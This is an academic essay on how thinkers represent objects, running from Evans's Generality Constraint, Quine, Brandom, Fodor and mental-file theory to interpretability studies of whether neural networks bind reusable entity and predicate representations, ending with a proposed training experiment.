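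Evans held that the most basic way to distinguish a material object from all others is by its kind and its location at a time. Let $\delta$ stand for an object identified in this way. To have the concept $F$ is to know what it would be for any such $\delta$ to be $F$. To have an adequate idea of $a$ is to know what it would be for any such $\delta$ to be $a$. The thinker can then understand the thought that $a$ is $F$ as true because, for some $\delta$,

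$$\delta = a \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \text{ is } F$$

For example, a person may never have wondered whether the highest mountain in the Alps is covered in snow. She can still understand the thought, because she knows what it would be for a mountain at a certain place to be the highest in the Alps, and what it would be for a mountain there to be covered in snow. The same explanation works for every combination of $a$ and $F$. It also relies on a single framework of places, an idea Evans took from Strawson.

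This second ground demands a lot of the thinker. Sainsbury (2025) points out in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* that Evans also thought proper names were easy to learn to use. If a person can learn to use "Cicero" from a passing remark, and this enables her to think about Cicero, then she can think about him without being able to distinguish him from everyone else. The argument from separable abilities does not have this problem.

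### Quine on identity and counting

W. V. Quine reached a related conclusion around 1960 from the way children learn to talk about objects. A small child may say "mama" when her mother is present and "water" when water is. This doesn't show whether she thinks of her mother as a person who leaves and returns, or uses "mama" the way she uses "water", for something there is sometimes more of. Learning "apple" is different because the child must also learn to tell an apple from some apple, the same apple from another one, and one apple from two.

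Quine argued that a speaker must be able to distinguish one from two, and the same from another, to refer to objects of a kind and not merely respond when they are present. He held that speakers draw these distinctions with a group of expressions that includes plurals, pronouns, numerals, "same", "every" and "some", and that nobody can tell what a speaker means by one of these expressions without considering how she uses the others. He concluded that a speaker needs the whole group to refer to objects.

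Quine's best-known example is a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or rabbit parts that are still attached. Pointing does not help, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and different translations of "same" would allow different translations of "gavagai". He concluded that no evidence could determine a single correct translation. This conclusion is much more controversial than the claim that these expressions depend on each other.

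Quantifiers, such as "some" and "every", let a speaker state that different properties belong to one thing. "There is an $x$ such that $x$ is white and $x$ is a rabbit" means more than that whiteness and rabbits are both present, because the repeated variable attributes both properties to the same object.

The experiments on infants cast some doubt on Quine's emphasis on language, since ten-month-olds have expectations about how many objects are behind a screen before they can use plurals. But Murez and Recanati distinguish the perceptual system that tracks objects from concepts, which occur in thought and are subject to standards of rationality. Quine could make a similar distinction and claim that infants track objects but do not yet refer to them. The evidence therefore suggests that telling objects apart does not require words, but it leaves open whether thinking about them requires some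 grasp of identity.

### Sellars and Brandom on inference

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom have a different reason for holding that concepts come in groups. In 1956, Sellars imagined a young man named John who sells ties in a shop with new electric lights. A blue tie looks green to him indoors, and he learns to say that it looks green, not that it is green. To understand this distinction, he must know the conditions in which things are the colour they look. Sellars concluded that nobody could have the concept of green without having many others.

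Brandom compares a person with a parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may respond as reliably as the person does, so responding reliably is not enough for having a concept. According to Brandom, the parrot does not understand what follows from calling something red, such as that it is coloured, or what this rules out, such as that it is green all over. Since inferences lead from one content to another, a thinker must have many concepts to have any.

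Brandom also applies this approach to words for particular objects. A person who knows that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals can infer "the inventor of bifocals walked" from "Benjamin Franklin walked", and vice versa. Inferences between predicates are not always reversible. For example, "Franklin walked" implies "Franklin moved", but "Franklin moved" does not imply "Franklin walked". Brandom holds that reversible substitution distinguishes terms for objects from predicates. On this view, understanding a name includes understanding what it would be for another term to refer to the same thing.

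### Fodor's case for atomism

Jerry Fodor rejected the idea that having one concept depends on having particular others. On his view, called *atomism*, a concept is a mental symbol that gets its content from a causal connection with something in the world. A symbol means "horse" because horses cause it to occur. A cow on a dark night may cause it too, but only because horses do, and horses would still cause it if cows never did. The symbol can have this meaning without the thinker holding any particular belief about horses. Quilty-Dunn defends a similar view, which he credits to Fodor, that concepts are simply representations of a certain sort and in principle require no particular mental abilities.

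Fodor's main argument against inferentialism is a dilemma. If every inference a person draws with a concept is essential to it, then two people who disagree about anything to do with horses have different concepts of a horse, and a person loses her old concept whenever she learns something new about horses. If only some inferences are essential, inferentialists need a way to tell which ones. The traditional answer is those that hold by definition, but Quine argued that no principled line separates definitions from other well-established beliefs, and Fodor agreed.

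Brandom partly accepts the first half of the dilemma. He holds that people rarely draw exactly the same inferences, and that they communicate by keeping track of the differences. This view may explain how conversations succeed, but makes it hard to say in what sense two people think the same thing.

Atomism is especially plausible for names. Recanati, in *Mental Files and Identity*, notes that someone may know only that Cicero was "a famous Roman orator", a description that fits many people, and still refer to Cicero. False beliefs needn't prevent reference either. Saul Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt, not Kurt Gödel, had proved the theorem for which Gödel is famous. A person whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved it would then have a false belief about Gödel, not a true one about Schmidt, because a chain of uses links the name back to Gödel. These examples show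 that no particular belief about Gödel is necessary to refer to him, but they don't show that a symbol could be a concept of Gödel if it could never occur in any inference.

Fodor held that human thoughts recombine, and explained this by a *language of thought*, in which mental symbols form sentences. But Grzankowski points out that a language of thought does not guarantee generality, because its grammar could allow the symbol for Sally to combine with "tall" but not with "short". Evans placed the structure of thoughts in their contents, while Fodor placed it in their vehicles, the inner sentences. Grzankowski instead attributes generality to the thinker's abilities, and argues that if thought and perception had different kinds of content, it would be harder to explain how people can believe what they see.

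### How much recombination does a concept need?

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists hold that a representation must recombine freely with others to count as a concept. They disagree about how free this recombination must be. Evans limited his constraint to combinations that make sense, which may exclude "Caesar is a prime number". Elisabeth Camp rejects this limit. She argues that a listener can infer from this sentence that Caesar is not divisible by two (unless he is the number two), and that listeners need such inferences to interpret metaphors such as Macbeth's "Life's but a walking shadow". If such sentences support inferences, she sees no good reason to deny that they can be true or false.

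Other philosophers hold that such sentences are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes syntactic, semantic and pragmatic explanations of why they sound wrong. Camp's position fits best with a pragmatic explanation, in which people can think that Caesar is a prime number but rarely have reason to say so. If she is right, the constraint requires more of a thinker than Evans supposed.

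Peter Carruthers argues in *Invertebrate Minds* that requiring thought to be fully general demands too much. He accepts that human thought is fully general, but explains this by the human capacity to suppose things, as when a child pretends that a banana is a telephone. Only a creature that already had beliefs and made plans could benefit from supposing things, so beliefs and plans must have come first, and full generality cannot be a condition for having them.

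His replacement is much weaker. If a creature can think that $a$ is $F$, it must be able to think that some other thing is $F$ and that $a$ has some other property, but it need not be able to combine all its concepts. In the table, "yes" marks the thoughts available to an imaginary animal that has concepts of three places and three properties.

| | has food | has water | is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
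| The oak | yes | yes | no |
| The lake | no | yes | yes |
| The rock | yes | no | yes |

The animal can think six of the nine thoughts, applying two properties to each place and each property to two places. That meets Carruthers's constraint but not Evans's, because the animal can never think that the oak is dangerous. Carruthers's constraint, though weaker, still excludes the system that locates sounds, provided that the system represents no distance except the one between the ears.

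Carruthers thinks that honeybees meet his constraint. In an experiment by Gould and Gould, bees learned to visit weak sugar solutions on a lake shore and on a boat in the middle of the lake. When the experimenters made both solutions much stronger, bees from each place returned to the hive and danced to show where the food was. Other bees flew to the shore but not to the boat. More of them followed the dances for the boat as the experimenters moved it towards the far shore, so they were not simply avoiding flight over water. Srinivasan and colleagues later got the same result. In another experiment, Menzel and colleagues released bees at unfamiliar points and tracked them by radar. After searching for a while, some bees flew straight to a feeder and then home.

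These results suggest that bees can combine a goal with different places, even along routes they have never flown. They don't show how many other things a bee can represent about a place. In a later chapter, Carruthers (2012) distinguishes several versions of the Generality Constraint and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that invertebrates have concepts.

Imogen Dickie also defends a weaker version of Evans's constraint, though she does not base it on animals. She objects to two arguments for the constraint and offers a new argument that someone who can think that $a$ is $F$ must be able to think of $a$ as having a reasonable range of other properties, and of a reasonable range of other things as $F$. How wide this range must be is a further question. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) classifies interpretations of the constraint along three dimensions, and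 criticises philosophers who appeal to it without specifying which interpretation they mean.

It may be better to treat recombination as a matter of degree, as Camp (2009) does in *Putting Thoughts to Work*. At one end of her scale are animals that recombine representations only when their surroundings prompt them to, and at the other are people, who can do so spontaneously. According to *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, Camp places animals that can reason about means and ends in between. That paper adds two more intermediate grades. A scale like this preserves Evans's insight that thoughts have reusable parts without requiring every part to combine with every other.

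### Cicero and Tully

These arguments all concern how a concept of an object connects with concepts of properties and of other objects. Gottlob Frege raised a different problem, about two concepts of the same object. The Roman orator Marcus Tullius Cicero is also known as Tully. A person who knows both names but does not realise they name the same man may accept "Cicero was a philosopher" and reject "Tully was a philosopher". She is mistaken but not irrational. She can also learn something new from "Cicero is Tully", but not from "Cicero is Cicero".

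Frege concluded that names have a *sense*, or mode of presentation, as well as a reference. Murez and Recanati state the resulting rule, known as Frege's Constraint: a minimally rational person who believes that an object is $F$ and also that it is not $F$ must be thinking of it under two different modes of presentation.

Frege thought of senses as descriptions that only one object fits. But people often use names without having such a description. Perception is also a problem for this view, because a person may see an object and touch it without realising that it is the same object, even if she cannot describe it at all. In an example by David Kaplan, a man sees himself in a mirror without recognising himself and thinks, "His pants are on fire". He does not react as he would if he thought, "My pants are on fire", although both thoughts are about him.

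For this reason, many philosophers now think of modes of presentation as *mental files*. On Recanati's account, a file stores information that a person gains through a relation to an object, such as seeing it or hearing its name. The relation determines what the file is about, so a file on Cicero remains about Cicero even if most of the information in it is false. *Concepts as plug-and-play devices* (Shea, 2022) likewise describes a concept as giving access to a body of information. For example, a person's concept of Paris lets them retrieve the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

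A file also determines which information a person can combine. Suppose she believes that Cicero was bald and that Tully was well-read. If both beliefs are in one file, she can conclude that some bald man was well-read. If they are in separate files, she needs another premise:

$$Fa,\; Ga \;\vdash\; \exists x\,(Fx \wedge Gx) \qquad\qquad Fa,\; Gb,\; a=b \;\vdash\; \exists x\,(Fx \wedge Gx)$$

John Campbell called the inference on the left *trading on identity* because it relies on the two beliefs being about the same object without including this as a premise.

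Explicit beliefs about identity may be too numerous to replace mental files. *Mental Files* (Goodman 2024), a survey of the theory, discusses an example by Kent Bach, who has many beliefs about his childhood friend Dick Holloway. If every pair of beliefs needed a further belief that both concern the same person, 20 beliefs would require 190 more. Bach considers it psychologically implausible that people represent all of these individually.

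A deeper problem, which Goodman traces to Campbell, is that beliefs about identity cannot by themselves connect other beliefs about the same object. Suppose Bach believes that $a$ was in his class and that $b$ lived three doors away, and then comes to believe that $a$ is $b$. The new belief helps him connect the first two only if he takes the $a$ in it to be the same person as the $a$ in the first belief. If that required another belief about identity, the same problem would arise for that belief, and so on without end. At some point, the mind must treat two beliefs as about one object without a further belief that they are. Formal languages do this by repeating a letter, and according to the theory of mental files, minds do it by storing the beliefs together.

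The same applies over time. John Perry pointed out that someone who believes on Monday that a storm will come "tomorrow", and on Tuesday that it will come "today", may have kept the same belief, but if she still believes on Tuesday that it will come "tomorrow", she has changed her mind. Perry explained continued belief by saying that a person has a mental file on a thing and updates it as she keeps track of that thing. This is close to Strawson's point that a thinker must be able to treat something as the same thing again.

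### Merging files or linking them

In 1974, Strawson compared a person who stores knowledge to a machine with a card for each known individual. When the machine learns that Cicero is Tully, it writes a new card with both names and everything from the two old cards, then throws the old ones away. The comparison explains how an identity statement can be informative by reorganising what the person already believes, even though it adds no new property to either card. Michael Lockwood had made a similar proposal in 1971.

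Recanati argues that people usually *link* files instead of merging them. Linked files remain separate, but information can pass between them, so the person can now infer that some bald man was well-read. Linking is also less risky, because she can remove the link if she later discovers that Cicero was not Tully. With a merged file, she might not be able to tell which beliefs came from which source.

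Merging would also eliminate files that are still useful. Suppose someone sees a man cutting his grass and recognises him as the linguist Noam Chomsky. Recanati holds that she links her file for the man she sees to her older file on Chomsky. She still needs the first file after recognising him, because it collects what she sees of him and lets her follow where he goes. Strawson's machine better suits the files that people associate with names, for which Recanati accepts a norm of one file per object.

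A person can have more than one file even for a single name. In an example of Kripke's, a man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician, and does not realise that they are the same person. He has two files for Paderewski, so he can make the same kind of mistake as someone who knows the names "Cicero" and "Tully" but does not realise that they refer to one man.

None of the earlier arguments requires a person to link every representation she has of one object. Someone who does not know that Cicero is Tully can still satisfy them. She can think that Cicero was bald, that Cicero was well-read, that Tully was bald and that Tully was well-read, so she fully meets the Generality Constraint. Both files belong to one consciousness, as Kant requires. Strawson's argument requires her to reidentify some things, but not everything she meets twice. She can count Roman orators and use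 "same" correctly, even though she will count one too many. She also knows what would follow if Cicero were Tully, which is the kind of understanding Brandom associates with names.

Integration within a file and linkage between files are therefore separate requirements. If this person stores in one file that Cicero was bald and that he was well-read, but cannot infer that some bald man was well-read, her reasoning is defective. If the two beliefs are in unlinked files, she only lacks the information that both files are about the same man. People are often in this position, for example when they fail to recognise a neighbour's voice on the telephone or do not know that an author writes under two names. Her failure to combine the beliefs is irrational only if she already accepts that Cicero is Tully.

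## Do these arguments apply to learned representations?

Kant, Strawson and Gareth Evans wrote about people, but their arguments suggest two claims that could also hold for neural networks. The first is that a state should be called a concept of Paris only if it is integrated with other states, for example by combining with many predicates. The second is a prediction that any system that deals well with cities, people and other objects will have integrated states.

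An experiment can refute only the prediction. If a network answered every question about Paris correctly from thousands of unconnected states, the prediction would be false, but a follower of Evans could keep Evans's view by concluding that the network has no concept of Paris.

Most of the philosophical arguments support the first claim. Brandom's parrot detects red things as well as a person does, so his argument gives no reason to expect a reliable system to have more than the parrot has. Strawson's argument comes closer to a prediction, because a system that has to keep track of things through interruptions needs some way to treat a thing it encounters again as the same thing.

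Economy is a more direct reason to expect integration. A network with a separate state for every combination of 10,000 entities and 500 properties would need five million states, while one with a reusable state for each entity and each property would need 10,500. But reusable states only reduce the number needed to represent combinations. The network still has to store which combinations are true, such as the fact that Oracle developed JDeveloper. Economy is therefore a good reason to expect representations to recombine, but a much weaker reason to expect a fact learned in one context to be available in others. In the reversal curse, it often isn't available.

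Neither claim requires a single vector for each entity. Someone with separate mental files for Cicero and Tully can satisfy the Generality Constraint. A network with different vectors for Paris in different contexts could too, as long as it can combine each vector with the same range of predicates.

### Building the conditions in

Richard Evans's Apperception Engine is one way to examine the prediction, because it has Kant's conditions built in. The engine receives a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a small logic program that would produce them. The program describes objects that persist, the properties they start with, and rules for how those properties change. Evans requires that some chain of relations connects all the objects, that every concept excludes another (as "on" excludes "off"), that no moment contains a contradiction, and that the rules lead from each moment to the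 next.

Evans and his colleagues reported that the engine predicted missing readings better than neural networks of the time on tasks that included simple tunes and the sequence puzzles used in intelligence tests. This is some evidence that integration helps when there is little data to learn from. However, unlike a neural network, the engine also searches for short programs in a logical language, so the comparison doesn't show how much the unity conditions contributed. It also doesn't show whether a network that learns from far more data would become integrated without such conditions.

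### Why training might produce unified features

Beckmann and Queloz argue that training on next-word prediction can lead a model to link its representations of the same entity. The training text describes the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways, and the words that follow depend on which bridge the text is about. Training will favour a feature that distinguishes the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if this improves the predictions, but the model won't learn a distinction that never improves them. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that connects the different manifestations of one entity as a basic form of *conceptual understanding*.

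Beckmann and Queloz also consider how such features connect. When a feature for "cat" is active, an MLP can activate features for "mammal" and "furriness". They compare these links to the connections between concepts that Sellars and Brandom emphasised. The associations are automatic, so they are not yet inferences, but they are closer to inference than the parrot's response is.

But Beckmann and Queloz stress that models usually reach an answer through several mechanisms in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. Another starts from the name, promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Both pathways contribute to the correct answer, so the answer is only partial evidence about how the model represents Jordan.

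Less reliable mechanisms can also override better ones. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms responded to the content, so a model was still less likely to accept a valid argument with an implausible premise, such as "All vegetations are institutions".

Evans's argument from separable abilities is harder to apply to networks, because a network with many parallel mechanisms may not use the same one for every thought with the same predicate. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study by Merullo and colleagues that separated weights that matter for many inputs from specialised weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the specialised weights, the model became worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in the prompt.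 Recalling stored facts therefore seems to depend more on specialised weights than reasoning or answering from a prompt does, which is consistent with the limits of the argument from economy.

### Fodor's conditions as tests

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick turned several of Fodor's conditions for concepts into experiments. Although Fodor was an atomist, he held that concepts are parts of thoughts and affect what a thinker does. Lovering and Pavlick tested five image models for these properties, using 18 artificial kinds of picture with names such as "dax". Each kind combines a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an outline (clean or fuzzy).

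| Condition | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change one of the three properties in the picture and see whether the predicted name changes accordingly | About 98% correct |
| Reuse | Train a probe for a property on some kinds of picture and test it on others | About 75% correct after the narrowest training, higher after broader training |
| Modularity | Erase one property from the activations and check that probes can still read the others | Mostly passed |
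| Causality | Erase one property and check that the system can no longer use it to predict the name | All models failed |

The grounding result depended partly on the training data. When 99% of the training pictures of each kind shared a colour specific to that kind, the pretrained models still named about 75% of pictures correctly after this association was removed, compared with 5.6% by chance. Models without pretraining did worse.

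In the last test, erasing layout should have made two kinds that differ only in layout indistinguishable, but the system still distinguished them far more often than chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the prediction may depend on a separate representation of the whole combination, such as "horizontal oval", even though its parts are also represented. The erasing method may also be at fault, because it removed only the most prominent direction for each property and could have left the same information in other directions. Removing more directions also erased information about the other properties. The failure therefore doesn't show that the representations have no effect.

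These tests concern properties of pictures, and each kind is a simple conjunction of features. A network can represent a clean horizontal oval as an unordered list of three features, but such a list is not enough to represent who did what to whom, or which of two cities has a new mayor.

### Are the concepts bound together?

A network with active features for cats, dogs and chasing may not represent that cats chase dogs, since the same features would be active for "dogs chase cats". Anna Tsvetkov raises this problem in a draft paper, *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* She is responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposes explaining networks in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as the belief that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco.

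Chalmers's evidence includes Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes can read the state of each of the 64 squares from its activations. Tsvetkov objects that a probe may combine pieces of information that the network keeps separate. The probe's success would then show that the network has enough information to determine whether a disc is on a certain square, but not that the network represents the proposition that a disc is there.

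Interventions provide a partial reply. Beckmann and Queloz report that when researchers altered the network's representation of a single disc, the network chose moves that were legal only in the altered position. Legal moves depend on which disc has which colour, so the network must have used information that linked the colour to the square, not just general features for "black" and "white".

Even so, Othello-GPT could have 192 independent directions, one for each combination of a square and a state (empty, mine or yours). Each would represent a complete fact about the board, but the network would have no part for "mine" that it reuses across squares. Evans's argument from separable abilities was meant to rule out a similar view of thought.

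### Does a word keep its encoding in different roles?

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks combine reusable parts. They describe a sentence as a set of *fillers*, such as "spy" and "poet", in *roles*, such as subject and object. Every filler has a vector $f_i$ and every role a vector $r_i$. Their hypothesis is that the network's activation for the sentence has approximately the form

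$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $\otimes$ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ convert the result into a vector of the right length. Unlike a sum of separate word vectors, this formula gives different results for "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy".

Suppose "spy" has the vector $(1,2)$, the subject role has $(1,0)$ and the object role has $(0,1)$. Listed row by row, the tensor products are $(1,0,2,0)$ for the spy as subject and $(0,1,0,2)$ for the spy as object. The cosine between them is 0, but moving each number one place to the right turns any filler's subject vector into its object vector. The word therefore has no single vector across roles, but its vector in one role can be translated into its vector in the other, and fillers and roles can still be recombined.

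The largest set of experiments tested GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on six tasks, which covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's activations for the input, then replaced them with the values from the formula. When the roles suited the task, this replacement lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points.

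They also used the fitted vectors to change an element's role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model should then continue as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way succeeded 98% of the time in one of the rewriting tasks. The average success rate across all 31 types of intervention was 90%.

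To test whether fillers and roles are separate parts, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when fitting the formula. For example, they fitted it on lists of letters in which C never came third, then tested it on lists in which C did. If each combination had its own unrelated vector, the formula could place the letters in new combinations correctly only by chance, which would be one time in six with three such letters. The formula did considerably better than that for almost every network they tested, including GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. In these networks, at least some combinations must have reusable parts.

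However, these combinations were probably in the networks' training data, because McCoy and colleagues withheld them only from the formula. They point out that networks often fail on combinations that were not in their training data. In one experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences that used "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn well-structured representations only for combinations in its training data. For example, in a simple model that stores one vector per word, the vector for "queen" might equal "king" minus "man" plus "woman", but the model could not produce that vector if "queen" were missing from the training text.

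Evans's constraint requires that a thinker be able to form combinations she has never formed before, so this evidence supports only part of it. The fillers were also mostly common nouns, letters and numbers, and "subject" is a position in a sentence rather than a property of an individual. Still, the results count against the view that networks in general store each combination as an unstructured whole.

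The structure also seems imperfect. McCoy and colleagues trained separate networks to reconstruct complex sentences from the activation at the full stop. The networks reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer activations, compared with 96% from activations produced by the formula. McCoy and colleagues interpret this to mean that language models only approximate a symbolic structure. If so, recombination in these models is a matter of degree, as Camp proposed for animals and people.

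### Correlation and misrepresentation

A state can correlate with an object without representing it, as smoke correlates with fire. Unlike smoke, a representation can be wrong, as when someone mistakes another bridge for the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose a feature that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge also activates for a photograph of another orange suspension bridge. Either the model has misrepresented that bridge, or the feature represents orange suspension bridges in general and there is no error. The correlation alone doesn't determine which description is right.

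Beckmann and Queloz accept that correlation is not enough, since any model that predicts text efficiently will have some internal variables that correlate with what the text is about. They also require, following recent work by Yetman and by Williams, that an internal state help cause the model's behaviour in a way that explains its success. The steering experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature gives some evidence that the feature meets the causal part of this requirement.

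An argument by Mollo and Millière has been used to explain how a feature could be wrong. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so helped animals survive. Similarly, training preserves an internal state because of its effects on the model's predictions, which may give that state the function of representing a particular thing. Its becoming active for something else would then be an error.

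This reply allows for error, but it doesn't fully settle what the feature represents. Training rewards correct predictions of words, so the feature's function might be to track texts about the bridge rather than the bridge itself. The two nearly always go together in ordinary training text. This uncertainty affects whether the feature counts as a concept of the bridge, but an experiment doesn't have to resolve it to establish whether "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the colored bridge in SF" lead to linked states.

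### Are internal states too fragile as evidence?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object to a common way of attributing mental states to language models. Researchers list the typical features of a belief, find an internal state with these features, and conclude that the model has a belief. Friedman and Duede argue that the methods for finding such states are too fragile to support this conclusion.

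One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may prepare her case on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Her belief and her assumption could both guide what she does and fit with her other plans. We can tell them apart only by seeing how she acts when the stakes or the evidence change. A probe trained on one set of true and false sentences can't distinguish the two. Such probes can fail even on simpler variations. For example, a truth classifier trained on affirmative sentences did not work on negated ones.

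Friedman and Duede propose starting from a model's behaviour in many kinds of conversation, then examining its internals to explain what that behaviour shows. They compare the problem to flight, which nobody could discover by examining a single feather. Their examples are beliefs, desires and intentions, but the objection extends naturally to concepts of objects. A direction that stands for Paris in travel guides may not do so in a history book or late in a long conversation, so finding it in one kind of text is weak evidence for a general representation of Paris.

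This is a good reason to repeat internal tests in many contexts, but not to abandon them, and Friedman and Duede don't suggest that we should. Behavioural tests have a corresponding weakness, because very different internal organisations can produce consistent answers about an entity, just as Kumar and colleagues' two networks produced matching skulls. Tests of integration, which change what the network has learned, avoid some of this weakness.

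### Turning the Generality Constraint into an experiment

An experiment on the Generality Constraint should state a new combination in the prompt and test whether the model can work with it. It should not ask the model to guess unknown facts, because a thinker can understand a thought without knowing whether it is true. The task should also require more than copying the name from the prompt, since a model can copy a name it has learned nothing about.

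An experimenter could invent 200 towns and 20 predicates, such as "has no power" and "is flooded", and train a model from scratch on ordinary text mixed with stories about these towns. The stories would leave out 400 of the 4,000 possible pairings, two for each town and 20 for each predicate. Lovering and Pavlick's pictures and McCoy and colleagues' lists suggest a similar division, but in this experiment the missing pairings would be new to both the network and the method of analysis.

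The stories would also teach ordinary facts, for example that the trains in Orvane are electric and those in Tessik run on diesel. If no story mentioned a power cut in either town, the test could state "Orvane has no power" or "Tessik has no power" and ask whether that town's trains are running. The answer should be no for Orvane and yes for Tessik, so the model has to combine the new predicate with what it has learned about each town. A model might fail even on familiar pairings, because the question requires an extra step of reasoning. The test should therefore measure how much worse the model does on new pairings than on familiar pairings of equally frequent towns and predicates.

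Some prompts should mention two towns and two predicates. If the model merely added a vector for each town and each predicate, it could not distinguish "$a$ is $F$ and $b$ is $G$" from "$a$ is $G$ and $b$ is $F$", because both would produce the same sum. With tensor products of entity vectors $f$ and predicate vectors $g$, the difference between the two is

$$(f_a \otimes g_F + f_b \otimes g_G) - (f_a \otimes g_G + f_b \otimes g_F) = (f_a - f_b)\otimes(g_F - g_G)$$

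This is zero only if the two towns or the two predicates have the same vector. So a model without binding would confuse exactly the pairs of thoughts in Evans's constraint.

To test the network's internals, the experimenter would fit McCoy and colleagues' formula to activations for the familiar pairings and use it to predict the activations for the new ones. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones should leave the answers unchanged. When the model gives wrong answers, the experimenter can instead check how close the real activations are to the predicted ones. The controls would be predictions for the wrong town and networks with random weights.

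| Answers about new pairings | Activations match the formula | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | The network recombines reusable parts and uses the result |
| Right | No | The network handles new pairings in a way the formula doesn't describe |
| Wrong | Yes | The network represents the new pairing, but later layers can't use it |
| Wrong | No | The network has separate states for familiar pairings, or can only combine parts in pairings it has met |

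The experimenter could then repeat the training with more pairings left out, until each town occurs with only two predicates. A model that fails at that point but succeeds with more varied stories would satisfy the constraint only within limits. If a model did well on familiar pairings but failed on new ones even when only a tenth of the pairings had been left out, that would be evidence against the prediction that systems which handle objects well have integrated states. Evans would deny that such a model has concepts of the towns, but Carruthers's weaker constraint would not require him to deny it.

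A model could pass all these tests and still treat two names for one town as names for different towns, just as a person might not know that Cicero and Tully are the same man. To test whether the model links the names, the stories would give Orvane a second name, "the Salt City", and say several times that both names refer to the same town. They would mention the electric trains only when calling the town Orvane. The prompt would then report a power cut in the Salt City and ask about its trains.
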